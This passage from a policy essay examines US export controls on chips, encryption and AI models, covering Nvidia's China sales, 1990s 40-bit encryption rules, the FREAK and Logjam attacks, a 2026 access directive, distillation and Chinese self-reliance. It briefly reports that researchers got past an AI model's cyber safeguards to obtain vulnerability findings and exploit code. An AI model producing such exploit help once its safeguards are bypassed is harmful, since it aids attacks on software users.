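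In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as fast as the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, Nvidia could ship China at most half as many of the chips as it shipped to US customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

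Chinese customs officials at first turned the H200 away too, but Beijing later allowed some purchases. It may have been reluctant because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or because it was holding out for a better chip. If it was holding out, the tactic worked, since Washington offered the much faster H200 five months after offering the H20.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it. The same day, China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the new rule on remote access, saying it interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries.

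Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and were friendly, but they left the disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the truce. Since then Washington has moved towards stricter controls. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the administration would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, Tao reports. The Senate Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

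### Is it futile?

Gupta and colleagues argue that controlling hardware is futile because officials are always reacting to the last chip. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20 chips and released in November 2024. Tencent got more out of the chips through software techniques, such as using only part of the model for each word and doing much of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers. The model matched the best openly available models on several standard tests.

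This shows that a company can train a good model on chips the rules allowed, but not that the rules made no difference. The paper says the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance. By Nvidia's figures, it has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to match one H100. American companies can use the same software techniques on faster chips. Gupta and colleagues also found a case in which Tencent researchers reported using banned H100s, though only eight of the chips.

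Chatham House argues more broadly that any single point of control will fail. It recommends adding limits on who can use powerful models and on what scale, so that a country would have to get round several controls at once. It accepts, though, that the chip controls restrict Chinese companies' computing power.

The best evidence on both sides may be Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Controls that miss that much have serious gaps. But closing those gaps completely would roughly double the American advantage. Rhodium Group forecasts a similar difference for 2027, with a twelvefold American advantage under strict enforcement and a sixfold advantage without it. By these estimates, the gaps greatly reduce the American advantage but still leave the United States far ahead in compute. Some of that advantage would exist without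 any controls, since American companies also spend more on chips.

Who has the chips also matters. Tavenner equates the 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. The chips are much less of a threat if hundreds of universities and resellers have a few racks each than if one developer has them all, and a more accurate count wouldn't show which is the case.

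Some of the largest flows of chips in 2025 and 2026 went through channels that American officials knew about and had decided to leave open, so the whack-a-mole comparison also gives evaders too much credit. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were worth three-quarters of the suspicious gap in Malaysian trade over two years. Megaspeed's purchases were larger than that gap, and Washington chose not to enforce an existing rule that could have restricted such sales.

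## Controls on things that can be copied: encryption and AI models

A smuggler who wants to supply China with 1,000 chips has to get all 1,000 across a border, but one copy of a computer program is enough, because whoever receives it can make more for almost nothing. The government that tried to keep the program at home can't take any of the copies back.

A control that kept 99.9 per cent of advanced chips out of China would be very successful, but the same reliability probably wouldn't protect a secret program for long, because a single leak can be copied. If 1,000 people have access to the program and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 63 per cent.

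A leak doesn't always give the target everything it wants. Programs go out of date, and a large AI model is useless without chips to run it on. A company can also keep a program on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet without giving them a copy.

### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the United States classed most encryption products as munitions, and exporting them required a license from the State Department. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software much more easily if its keys were only 40 bits long, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

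A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the 40-bit key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent $250,000 on a machine that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The full-strength browsers available to Americans used 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for any such search to get through.

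By then anyone who wanted strong encryption could have it. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in 1996. The rules also allowed printed books to be exported, so PGP's source code could legally leave the United States on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of it and rebuilt the program.

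Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. The government had told him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The case left the constitutional question unsettled, but it showed that controls on publishing code can be challenged on free-speech grounds, unlike controls on shipping lithography machines.

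### What the intelligence agencies gained

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to read other countries' communications would inevitably decline. The agencies wanted export controls to delay that decline, and never expected to keep strong encryption from the world permanently. Because companies had to submit each product they wanted to export, licensing also let the government study it in detail and influence its design. This resembles what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

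The National Research Council committee, 13 of whose 16 members had clearance to see classified material, took this case seriously. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step and letting companies export 56-bit products easily. It argued that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust.

The delay may have worked despite PGP's spread, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for about five years the standard browser outside North America came with 40-bit keys. Keys that short would have helped an agency collecting ordinary traffic in bulk, even if a foreign ministry or a careful criminal could easily get something better. Public evidence is not enough to judge how much useful intelligence this produced.

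According to the Council, the controls also reduced the supply of strong encryption products in the United States. A company that sold one version everywhere had to make it weak enough to export, and selling two versions cost more.

The Council warned that the controls might also help foreign competitors. Brokat, a German company, sold banks an add-on that gave strong encryption to customers using the export version of a browser. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some of those products would have existed without the controls, but their availability made it hard to argue that American controls still kept strong encryption from anyone willing to pay for it.

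The Clinton administration loosened the rules in stages. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the controls failed, because knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software. That conclusion is fair if the goal was to deny others the technology, but the officials who talked to the Council had hoped only for a delay, and they probably got a few years.

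### FREAK and Logjam

Many websites and browsers kept supporting weak, export-grade encryption after the export rules were relaxed in 2000, so that they could still connect to old software. In 2015, researchers showed how attackers could use it against people with modern browsers.

Researchers announced the first flaw, FREAK, in March. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two use one long key to agree on a shorter key for the rest of the connection. The 1992 rules had limited the longer key to 512 bits in exported software. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wifi connection, could alter the browser's opening message so that the browser appeared to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, and a faulty browser accepted it. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power.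 Many websites kept using the same key until the server restarted, so breaking it once could expose many visitors.

When the researchers first scanned websites with certificates that browsers trusted, more than a third were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's public website. The faulty browsers included Apple's Safari and the one built into many Android phones.

Logjam, announced in May 2015, used a similar trick on a different way of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable sites relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break into an individual connection in about a minute.

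Software companies share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old code. There is also little public evidence that criminals used either flaw on a large scale. But the weaker product the government had asked for to give foreigners ended up endangering Americans. Browsers and websites have to work with each other, so a weakness built for one country can spread to all of them. Nvidia's slower chips for China don't carry this risk, because an American data centre never has to work with them.

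### The 2025 rule on model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they would fit on a 2-terabyte portable drive.

Besides limiting chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights under export control for the first time. It required a licence to send a model's weights anywhere in the world if the developer kept them private and training had taken at least 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of it took effect, so there is no evidence of how well the controls on weights would have worked.

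The rule did not control open-source models, as Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* points out. With those models exempt, the rule could add fairly little, because the developer of a closed model already has a strong commercial reason to guard the weights, which are its product. A licence requirement could have given the government a say in which foreign data centres held the weights and how securely, but it would have done little to prevent theft, which bypasses licensing.

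### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected organisations could use it for defensive security work. Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, could have access to either version.

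Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both versions for everyone that day, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called this a narrow problem and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the directive withheld a capability that foreigners could get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had concerns beyond this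 code. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities.

The directive didn't go through the multi-department review that ordinary licence applications can receive. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no such review was required.

Its legal basis was also shaky. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees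 in Canada sued on 23 June.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often.

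Anthropic promised government testers more early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. This gave the government a chance to study products before the public could use them, much as encryption licensing had.

### The lesson allies drew

Allied governments had received no warning and, at first, no exemption. At a G7 summit the following week, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, Newsday (2026) reported. At the summit he also sought European access to the American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

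Many European politicians also concluded that they shouldn't depend on AI that a foreign government can switch off, but acting on that will be much harder. Nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed a package to reduce dependence on foreign technology. It aimed for €422 billion of investment over a decade without saying exactly where the money would come from. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, notes that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet the package's strong standard for European control.

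Woodward and Rogoyski compare the shutdown with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it couldn't be certain the signal would always be available. But Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries could train their own AI models at the leaders' pace. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a backup.

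Companies tried to use the directive to win customers. The day after it was issued, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could run it without worrying about borders. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This advertising was certainly a response to the directive. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the releases themselves as responses too, but Z.ai must have been working on its model long before the directive, because training a large model takes much longer than a day.

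They also argue that the directive locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own labs' best models, since more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad. This overstates the problem, because American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, wherever they trained.

### Open weights and distillation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use and improve the trained model without needing the chips that produced it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that versions adapted by outside developers often equalled or beat the original on standard tests, especially among small models. Chinese developers have heavily used American open models as well as Chinese ones, so American releases have helped to weaken the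 United States' own export controls.

Jin and colleagues also looked at how often developers copied open AI projects to work on them. Around major American policy decisions, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for China, or about one extra copy for every seven projects, and by 0.012 for the United States. The Chinese increase fits the theory that controls push Chinese developers towards open models, but the study shows only a correlation, and new models released in the same weeks could have had a similar effect.

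Distillation can get around controls even when a model's weights stay secret. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns to imitate the strong one, so its developer doesn't have to rediscover everything the strong model learned. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

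Distillation doesn't require the weights to leave the company, so a control on weights can't prevent it. A control on access could, which gives the Commerce Department an argument for treating access as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical of that argument. The rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program in the United States as an export of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work out the source code from the program.

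Developers can look for distillation themselves and close suspicious accounts. But they sell their models' answers, and a customer collecting those answers to train a rival model may look much like an ordinary heavy user.

These routes have closed part of the gap with the best American models. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help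 from them.

Those results support both sides. Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a weakly defended network by itself, and no American rule can now withdraw it. But the most dangerous ability was available only in closed models, so controls on access could still restrict it.

Distillation's contribution is much harder to measure, because a developer that copies a rival this way has good reason not to disclose it. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation could widen the American lead through 2027. That forecast assumes distillation is helping Chinese developers keep up, but doesn't separate its effect from that of the chips. If these developers do rely on distillation, they have to repeat it whenever a better American model appears. Cutting off their access to American models would then slow the next round, but they would keep what their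 models had already learned.

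## When denial pushes the target to build its own

An embargo can help a country start making the product it can no longer import. Suppose a Chinese company can buy either a good American chip or a mediocre Chinese one. While both are on sale, it buys the American chip, and the Chinese designer misses out on the revenue and feedback it needs to improve. After an embargo, the company has to buy the Chinese chip and may lend its own engineers to help improve it. If the company worries about losing other imports, it will start buying Chinese versions of those too. The government then has a stronger argument for subsidies, and investors can see a group of customers with few alternatives.

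An embargo also makes the Chinese designer's job harder, because the designer may lose its design software, the foreign factory that made its chips, and colleagues abroad who knew how to solve its problems. In the earlier model, s would fall at first and rise later only if domestic suppliers became good enough. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the embargo mainly removes a competing product or the means of making one.

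### French cotton during the Napoleonic Wars

In 1803 machine-spun cotton yarn cost twice as much in France as in Britain. French spinners knew about the British machines and had recruited British engineers to build some, but hadn't adopted them on a large scale. Napoleon then tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2014) uses the result as a natural experiment.

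The blockade worked much better in the north than in the south. British exports to northern Europe fell to about a fifth of their peak, while exports to southern Europe tripled. British yarn bound for northern France had to take a long and expensive detour, but the route to southern France barely changed. Juhász measured the detours from shipping reports in *Lloyd's List*, a London newspaper, and collected figures on spinning machinery from handwritten French records.

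French departments (administrative districts) where trade with Britain became much more expensive added more machinery than those where the cost rose only a little. The difference in added capacity between departments at the 75th and 25th percentiles of cost increase was about as large as the average department's entire spinning capacity at the end of the blockade. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt, showed no such pattern.

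The effect on cotton was still visible in 1840, when the departments that had ended the wars with more spinning capacity produced more and had more productive firms. Tariffs still protected French mills then, so this doesn't prove they could have survived free trade, although French cotton exports had grown. Juhász (2018), the published version of the paper, adds that these departments had higher industrial output per person only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

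Britain banned the export of machines throughout this period. Before the wars, it sold France yarn but not the machines to make it, and the French industry stayed small. The industry grew when cheap British yarn became hard to get. Selling China chips while denying it chipmaking machines has the same structure.

The comparison has limits. French spinners could still get raw cotton, which didn't come from Britain, whereas American controls cut off machines, software and parts as well as competing chips. Juhász also warned, in an article from the American Economic Association, against using the result to argue for protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people much more easily. Export controls restrict those movements, though, so the warning applies less to Chinese chips than to most industries.

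### What American controls did to Chinese firms

In 2007 BIS began requiring licences for goods that might end up with the Chinese military. It had planned to cover 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses customs, research and patent records up to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

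The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so they replaced only part of the loss by buying elsewhere. Relative to the comparison group, they raised research spending by 49.1 per cent and filed 41.3 per cent more patent applications, in both restricted and unrestricted technologies. Private firms accounted for most of the increase. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

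Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their related patent applications by 361 per cent, but from a low base. They went from about one application a year for every 50 firms to about one for every 11. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, so they would have missed any that went out of business before then.

BIS had chosen which goods to drop partly because they were less important militarily, so the two groups of firms may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also leave open whether the extra patenting and research led to lasting improvements in technology, and a firm can file many patents without being able to build what it used to import.

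The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) finds the opposite effect for companies on the Entity List. It compares firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent when adjusted for quality using how often later patents cited them.

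The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents than before. Firms that already had large stocks of patents suffered less, and firms in fields that supplied ideas to the sanctioned ones became slightly more inventive.

These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues if losing access to a product encourages research and losing research partners damages it. Timing may also explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule, while many of the firms in Cao and colleagues' study were added to the list only in 2018 or 2019 and had less time to recover. Neither study covers the chip controls of 2022, which cut off far more technology at once.

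Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied patents that companies filed across borders between 2015 and 2020. They found that the US-China dispute had no significant overall effect on the flow of knowledge between the two countries, but strongly reduced it in a few fields. Those fields tended to rely heavily on basic science, which is hard to replace with a larger budget or a guaranteed customer.

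A buyer can also switch to another foreign supplier. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, reports that American chip exports fell after unilateral American measures, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. According to Lawfare, Federal Reserve researchers also found that Chinese firms turned to suppliers outside the United States, including some in China. Buyers have fewer alternatives when many countries impose sanctions together. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Western countries restricted trade with Russia in 2022, Russian imports of the sanctioned goods from those countries fell by 55 per cent.

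### Huawei and SMIC

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in 2019. Google could no longer provide its services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. Huawei could still design advanced chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan, until the wider foreign direct product rule stopped that in September 2020. BIS added SMIC, the obvious replacement for TSMC, to the Entity List that December.

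Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. It still kept research spending at more than 140 billion yuan (about $22 billion). With less money and many missing parts to replace, Huawei was now an eager customer for Chinese suppliers it had previously had little reason to use.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, the phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. Three years after the cut-off, Huawei was using an older generation of chip than in its flagship phone of October 2020, which had a 5-nanometre chip from TSMC. A few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro's release, Apple introduced a 3-nanometre phone chip. Many people in Washington took Huawei's phone as proof that the controls had failed, but the cut-off had set Huawei back by several years. It had also given SMIC a large customer for its most difficult process.

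Huawei's AI processors, called Ascend, matter more for the present controls. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes production figures, so estimates come from officials, analysts and leaks. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Ascend chips, meaning the share that work, was about 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading processor, the 910C, in 2026.

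At a 40 per cent yield, Huawei could probably get enough wafers for that plan, though the processors would be expensive. Each 910C contains two large chips. If a wafer holds 80 of them and 40 per cent work, it provides 32 good chips, enough for 16 processors. Making 600,000 processors would then take roughly 37,500 wafers a year, or about 3,100 a month. That is a small part of the low tens of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers that SMIC was reportedly making each month, although phone chips compete for the same production lines.

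Some Ascend processors also contain chips that SMIC didn't make. Officials told CSIS in 2025 that TSMC had produced more than two million Ascend chips for Huawei through another company, enough for about a million 910C processors. Until those stocks run out, growth in Ascend sales is therefore partly evidence of evasion of the export controls.

According to a projection in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), Huawei's Ascend chips will have about 60 per cent of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. The article estimates that the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100. The captive market has also helped smaller companies such as Biren, a Chinese chip designer whose revenue rose nearly 2,000 per cent to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, from only about $9 million.

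Better hardware won't be enough if developers have to rewrite their programs to use it. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model. Chinese developers had little reason to help with that while they could easily buy Nvidia chips, whose software they already knew.

### Lithography and memory

Chinese toolmakers are now strong in etching, which carves patterns into a wafer, and in deposition, which lays thin films on it. Their lithography tools are still far behind, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

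The most advanced lithography machines that Chinese factories can import use deep ultraviolet light and print through a thin layer of water. SMIC's 7-nanometre process depends on these "immersion" machines. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna began producing a Chinese version, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report based on anonymous sources, puts output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027.

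The Chinese machines are also less reliable, perform worse and still use some critical Japanese parts. Even so, they arrived early. Only a month before, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China wouldn't make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, since five machines a year hardly count as commercial scale, but it looks much less likely if output reaches 20 in 2027.

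Extreme ultraviolet lithography is much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine in Shenzhen, and James notes that it had made no chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype of the light source alone. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the source's power was 15 watts and that the company claimed 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. ASML's source had reached 250 watts by 2017. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory using it makes fewer chips.

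The company promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. State-funded projects also need results to show. An older Chinese lithography machine attracted attention a few years ago, but Ahn hasn't heard of anyone using it in mass production.

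Memory may hold Huawei back sooner than lithography does. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked and connected vertically so that data can move quickly. Since the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024, Chinese companies have relied on stockpiles, smuggling and whatever they can make themselves. China's memory makers had a record year in 2026, but none was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells processors with its own high-bandwidth memory but hasn't said who makes that memory.

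*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Huawei moved the launch of its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers to find their own memory for the processor. It also describes a possible solution, a new kind of memory stack that Huawei's researchers are due to present in February 2027. The stack has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the latest international standard. More connections can make up for slower memory chips, since each connection has to carry less. This is a clever way around a shortage of the best chips, but it requires bonding five layers of wafers very precisely, and a conference paper won't show whether Huawei can do that cheaply thousands of times a day.

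### Chips or machines?

Ben Thompson proposes selling China chips but restricting chipmaking machines more tightly. Huawei would then have to compete with Nvidia for customers, while SMIC would struggle to expand. The history of French cotton supports the idea, since French spinners did little with British machines until British yarn became expensive.

But Napoleon shut the yarn out, not Britain. The target's government can create a captive market itself, as Beijing did when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. If Beijing lets companies buy only the chips that Huawei can't yet supply, American sales will help China's AI developers without taking much business from Huawei. Thompson's proposal would work better if Chinese companies were free to choose which chips they buy.

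Restricting machines also creates captive markets. A Chinese factory that already has ASML machines has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. If it could no longer buy new ASML machines or have its old ones repaired, it would have to try the Chinese alternative. Analysts interviewed in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) thought ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States intervened. The MATCH Act, one of the bills in the House's defence package, would restrict servicing as well as sales, so it could affect machines already in Chinese factories.

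The delay would still probably be much longer for machines than for chips. Chinese companies already design usable AI processors, but they can make only a handful of immersion machines a year and no working extreme ultraviolet ones. Restricting service could reduce China's output within months, while Chinese toolmakers would need years to fill the gap. Washington would again need its allies' cooperation.

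### Starting a drive or speeding it up

China's effort to make its own chips began well before the controls. In June 2014 the government published a plan for the industry, and that autumn it set up a national investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. The next year's industrial strategy, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for replacing imports. Huawei was still buying freely from American suppliers at the time. Supporters of the controls conclude that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance whatever Washington did, and they are right that the controls didn't start the effort.

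The controls could still have sped it up. In 2020 factories in China supplied only about 16 per cent of the chips the country used, according to the research firm IC Insights, and foreign companies owned most of that production. Six years of subsidies hadn't persuaded Chinese buyers to give up better imports. The government raised a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. It may have raised these larger funds because the controls alarmed it, or simply because it had decided the first fund was too small.

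Chinese science had also been growing for a long time. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (June 2026), Chen and Esposito searched 6.7 million Chinese patents for scientific phrases and looked for those phrases in earlier research papers from around the world. In 2000, papers from China made up 1 per cent of the matches and papers from the United States 32 per cent. China passed the United States in 2021, and by 2025 China's share was 26 per cent and the United States' share was 17 per cent.

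The shift was greatest for recent ideas. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share that first appeared in a Chinese paper rose from 7 to 46 per cent. Chen and Esposito infer that restricting access to American science is losing its effect. But their method can't detect the tacit knowledge needed to make a lithography machine work, and nearly three-quarters of all matches in 2025 were still to science from outside China.

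The study doesn't test whether controls caused the change. If controls had been the main cause, we might expect self-reliance to have risen faster in strategic technologies such as chips and AI than elsewhere. It rose from 2 to 24 per cent in those fields, about the same as in patents overall. A long trend across all of Chinese science looks more like the result of decades of spending on universities and research.

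A better test for chipmaking would borrow the design that Liu and colleagues used. Researchers could compare tools that Chinese factories lost access to in October 2022 with similar tools they could still import, and track the share of each that the factories bought from Chinese makers before and after. If both shares rose at the same pace, the drive that began in 2014 would be the more likely explanation. A sudden rise for the restricted tools would suggest that the controls had sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers. The test would probably understate the effect of the controls, because a factory that fears the next round will also replace tools it can still buy. Purchasing records that gave the reason for each switch would help correct for this.

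### Why rare earths stayed Chinese

China has also restricted exports that other countries depend on. Rare earths are a group of metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In 2010, when China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply, it cut its export quotas by roughly 40 per cent and halted shipments to Japan for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat. Some prices rose more than tenfold within a year or so.

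Buyers responded much as the theory of substitution predicts. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company with a processing plant in Malaysia, and gradually reduced its dependence on China from about 90 to 60 per cent. The American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Liu and colleagues cite research by Alfaro and others showing that the quota cuts encouraged new supply and spurred innovation in the industries that used rare earths most.

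Then prices collapsed, and China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Molycorp went bankrupt that year. Its mine later reopened under new owners, but for years they sent the ore to China for processing. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made with them, and within weeks Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets. By then China mined a smaller share of the world's rare earths than in 2010, but it still did about nine-tenths of the refining and made an even larger share of the strongest magnets.

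Companies had fifteen years to build refineries, but few had a reason to. A refinery outside China would have had higher costs, and its customers could return to the cheaper supplier once Chinese exports resumed. Many manufacturers needed only small amounts, so they could use less or keep a stockpile instead of paying for a new industry. Refining also produces toxic waste and requires experience that few engineers outside China had. Western governments mostly left the problem to the market once the shortage was over. In July 2025, the American Defense Department guaranteed the California mine's owner a minimum price for ten years, at nearly twice the market price then.

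Restoring supply can therefore weaken substitutes, as long as buyers are free to return to their old supplier, as Western manufacturers did. Chinese AI companies may want to return to Nvidia just as much, but they need permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and China's government has spent too much on Huawei and SMIC to give it readily.

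## Whether the chip controls have preserved the American lead in AI

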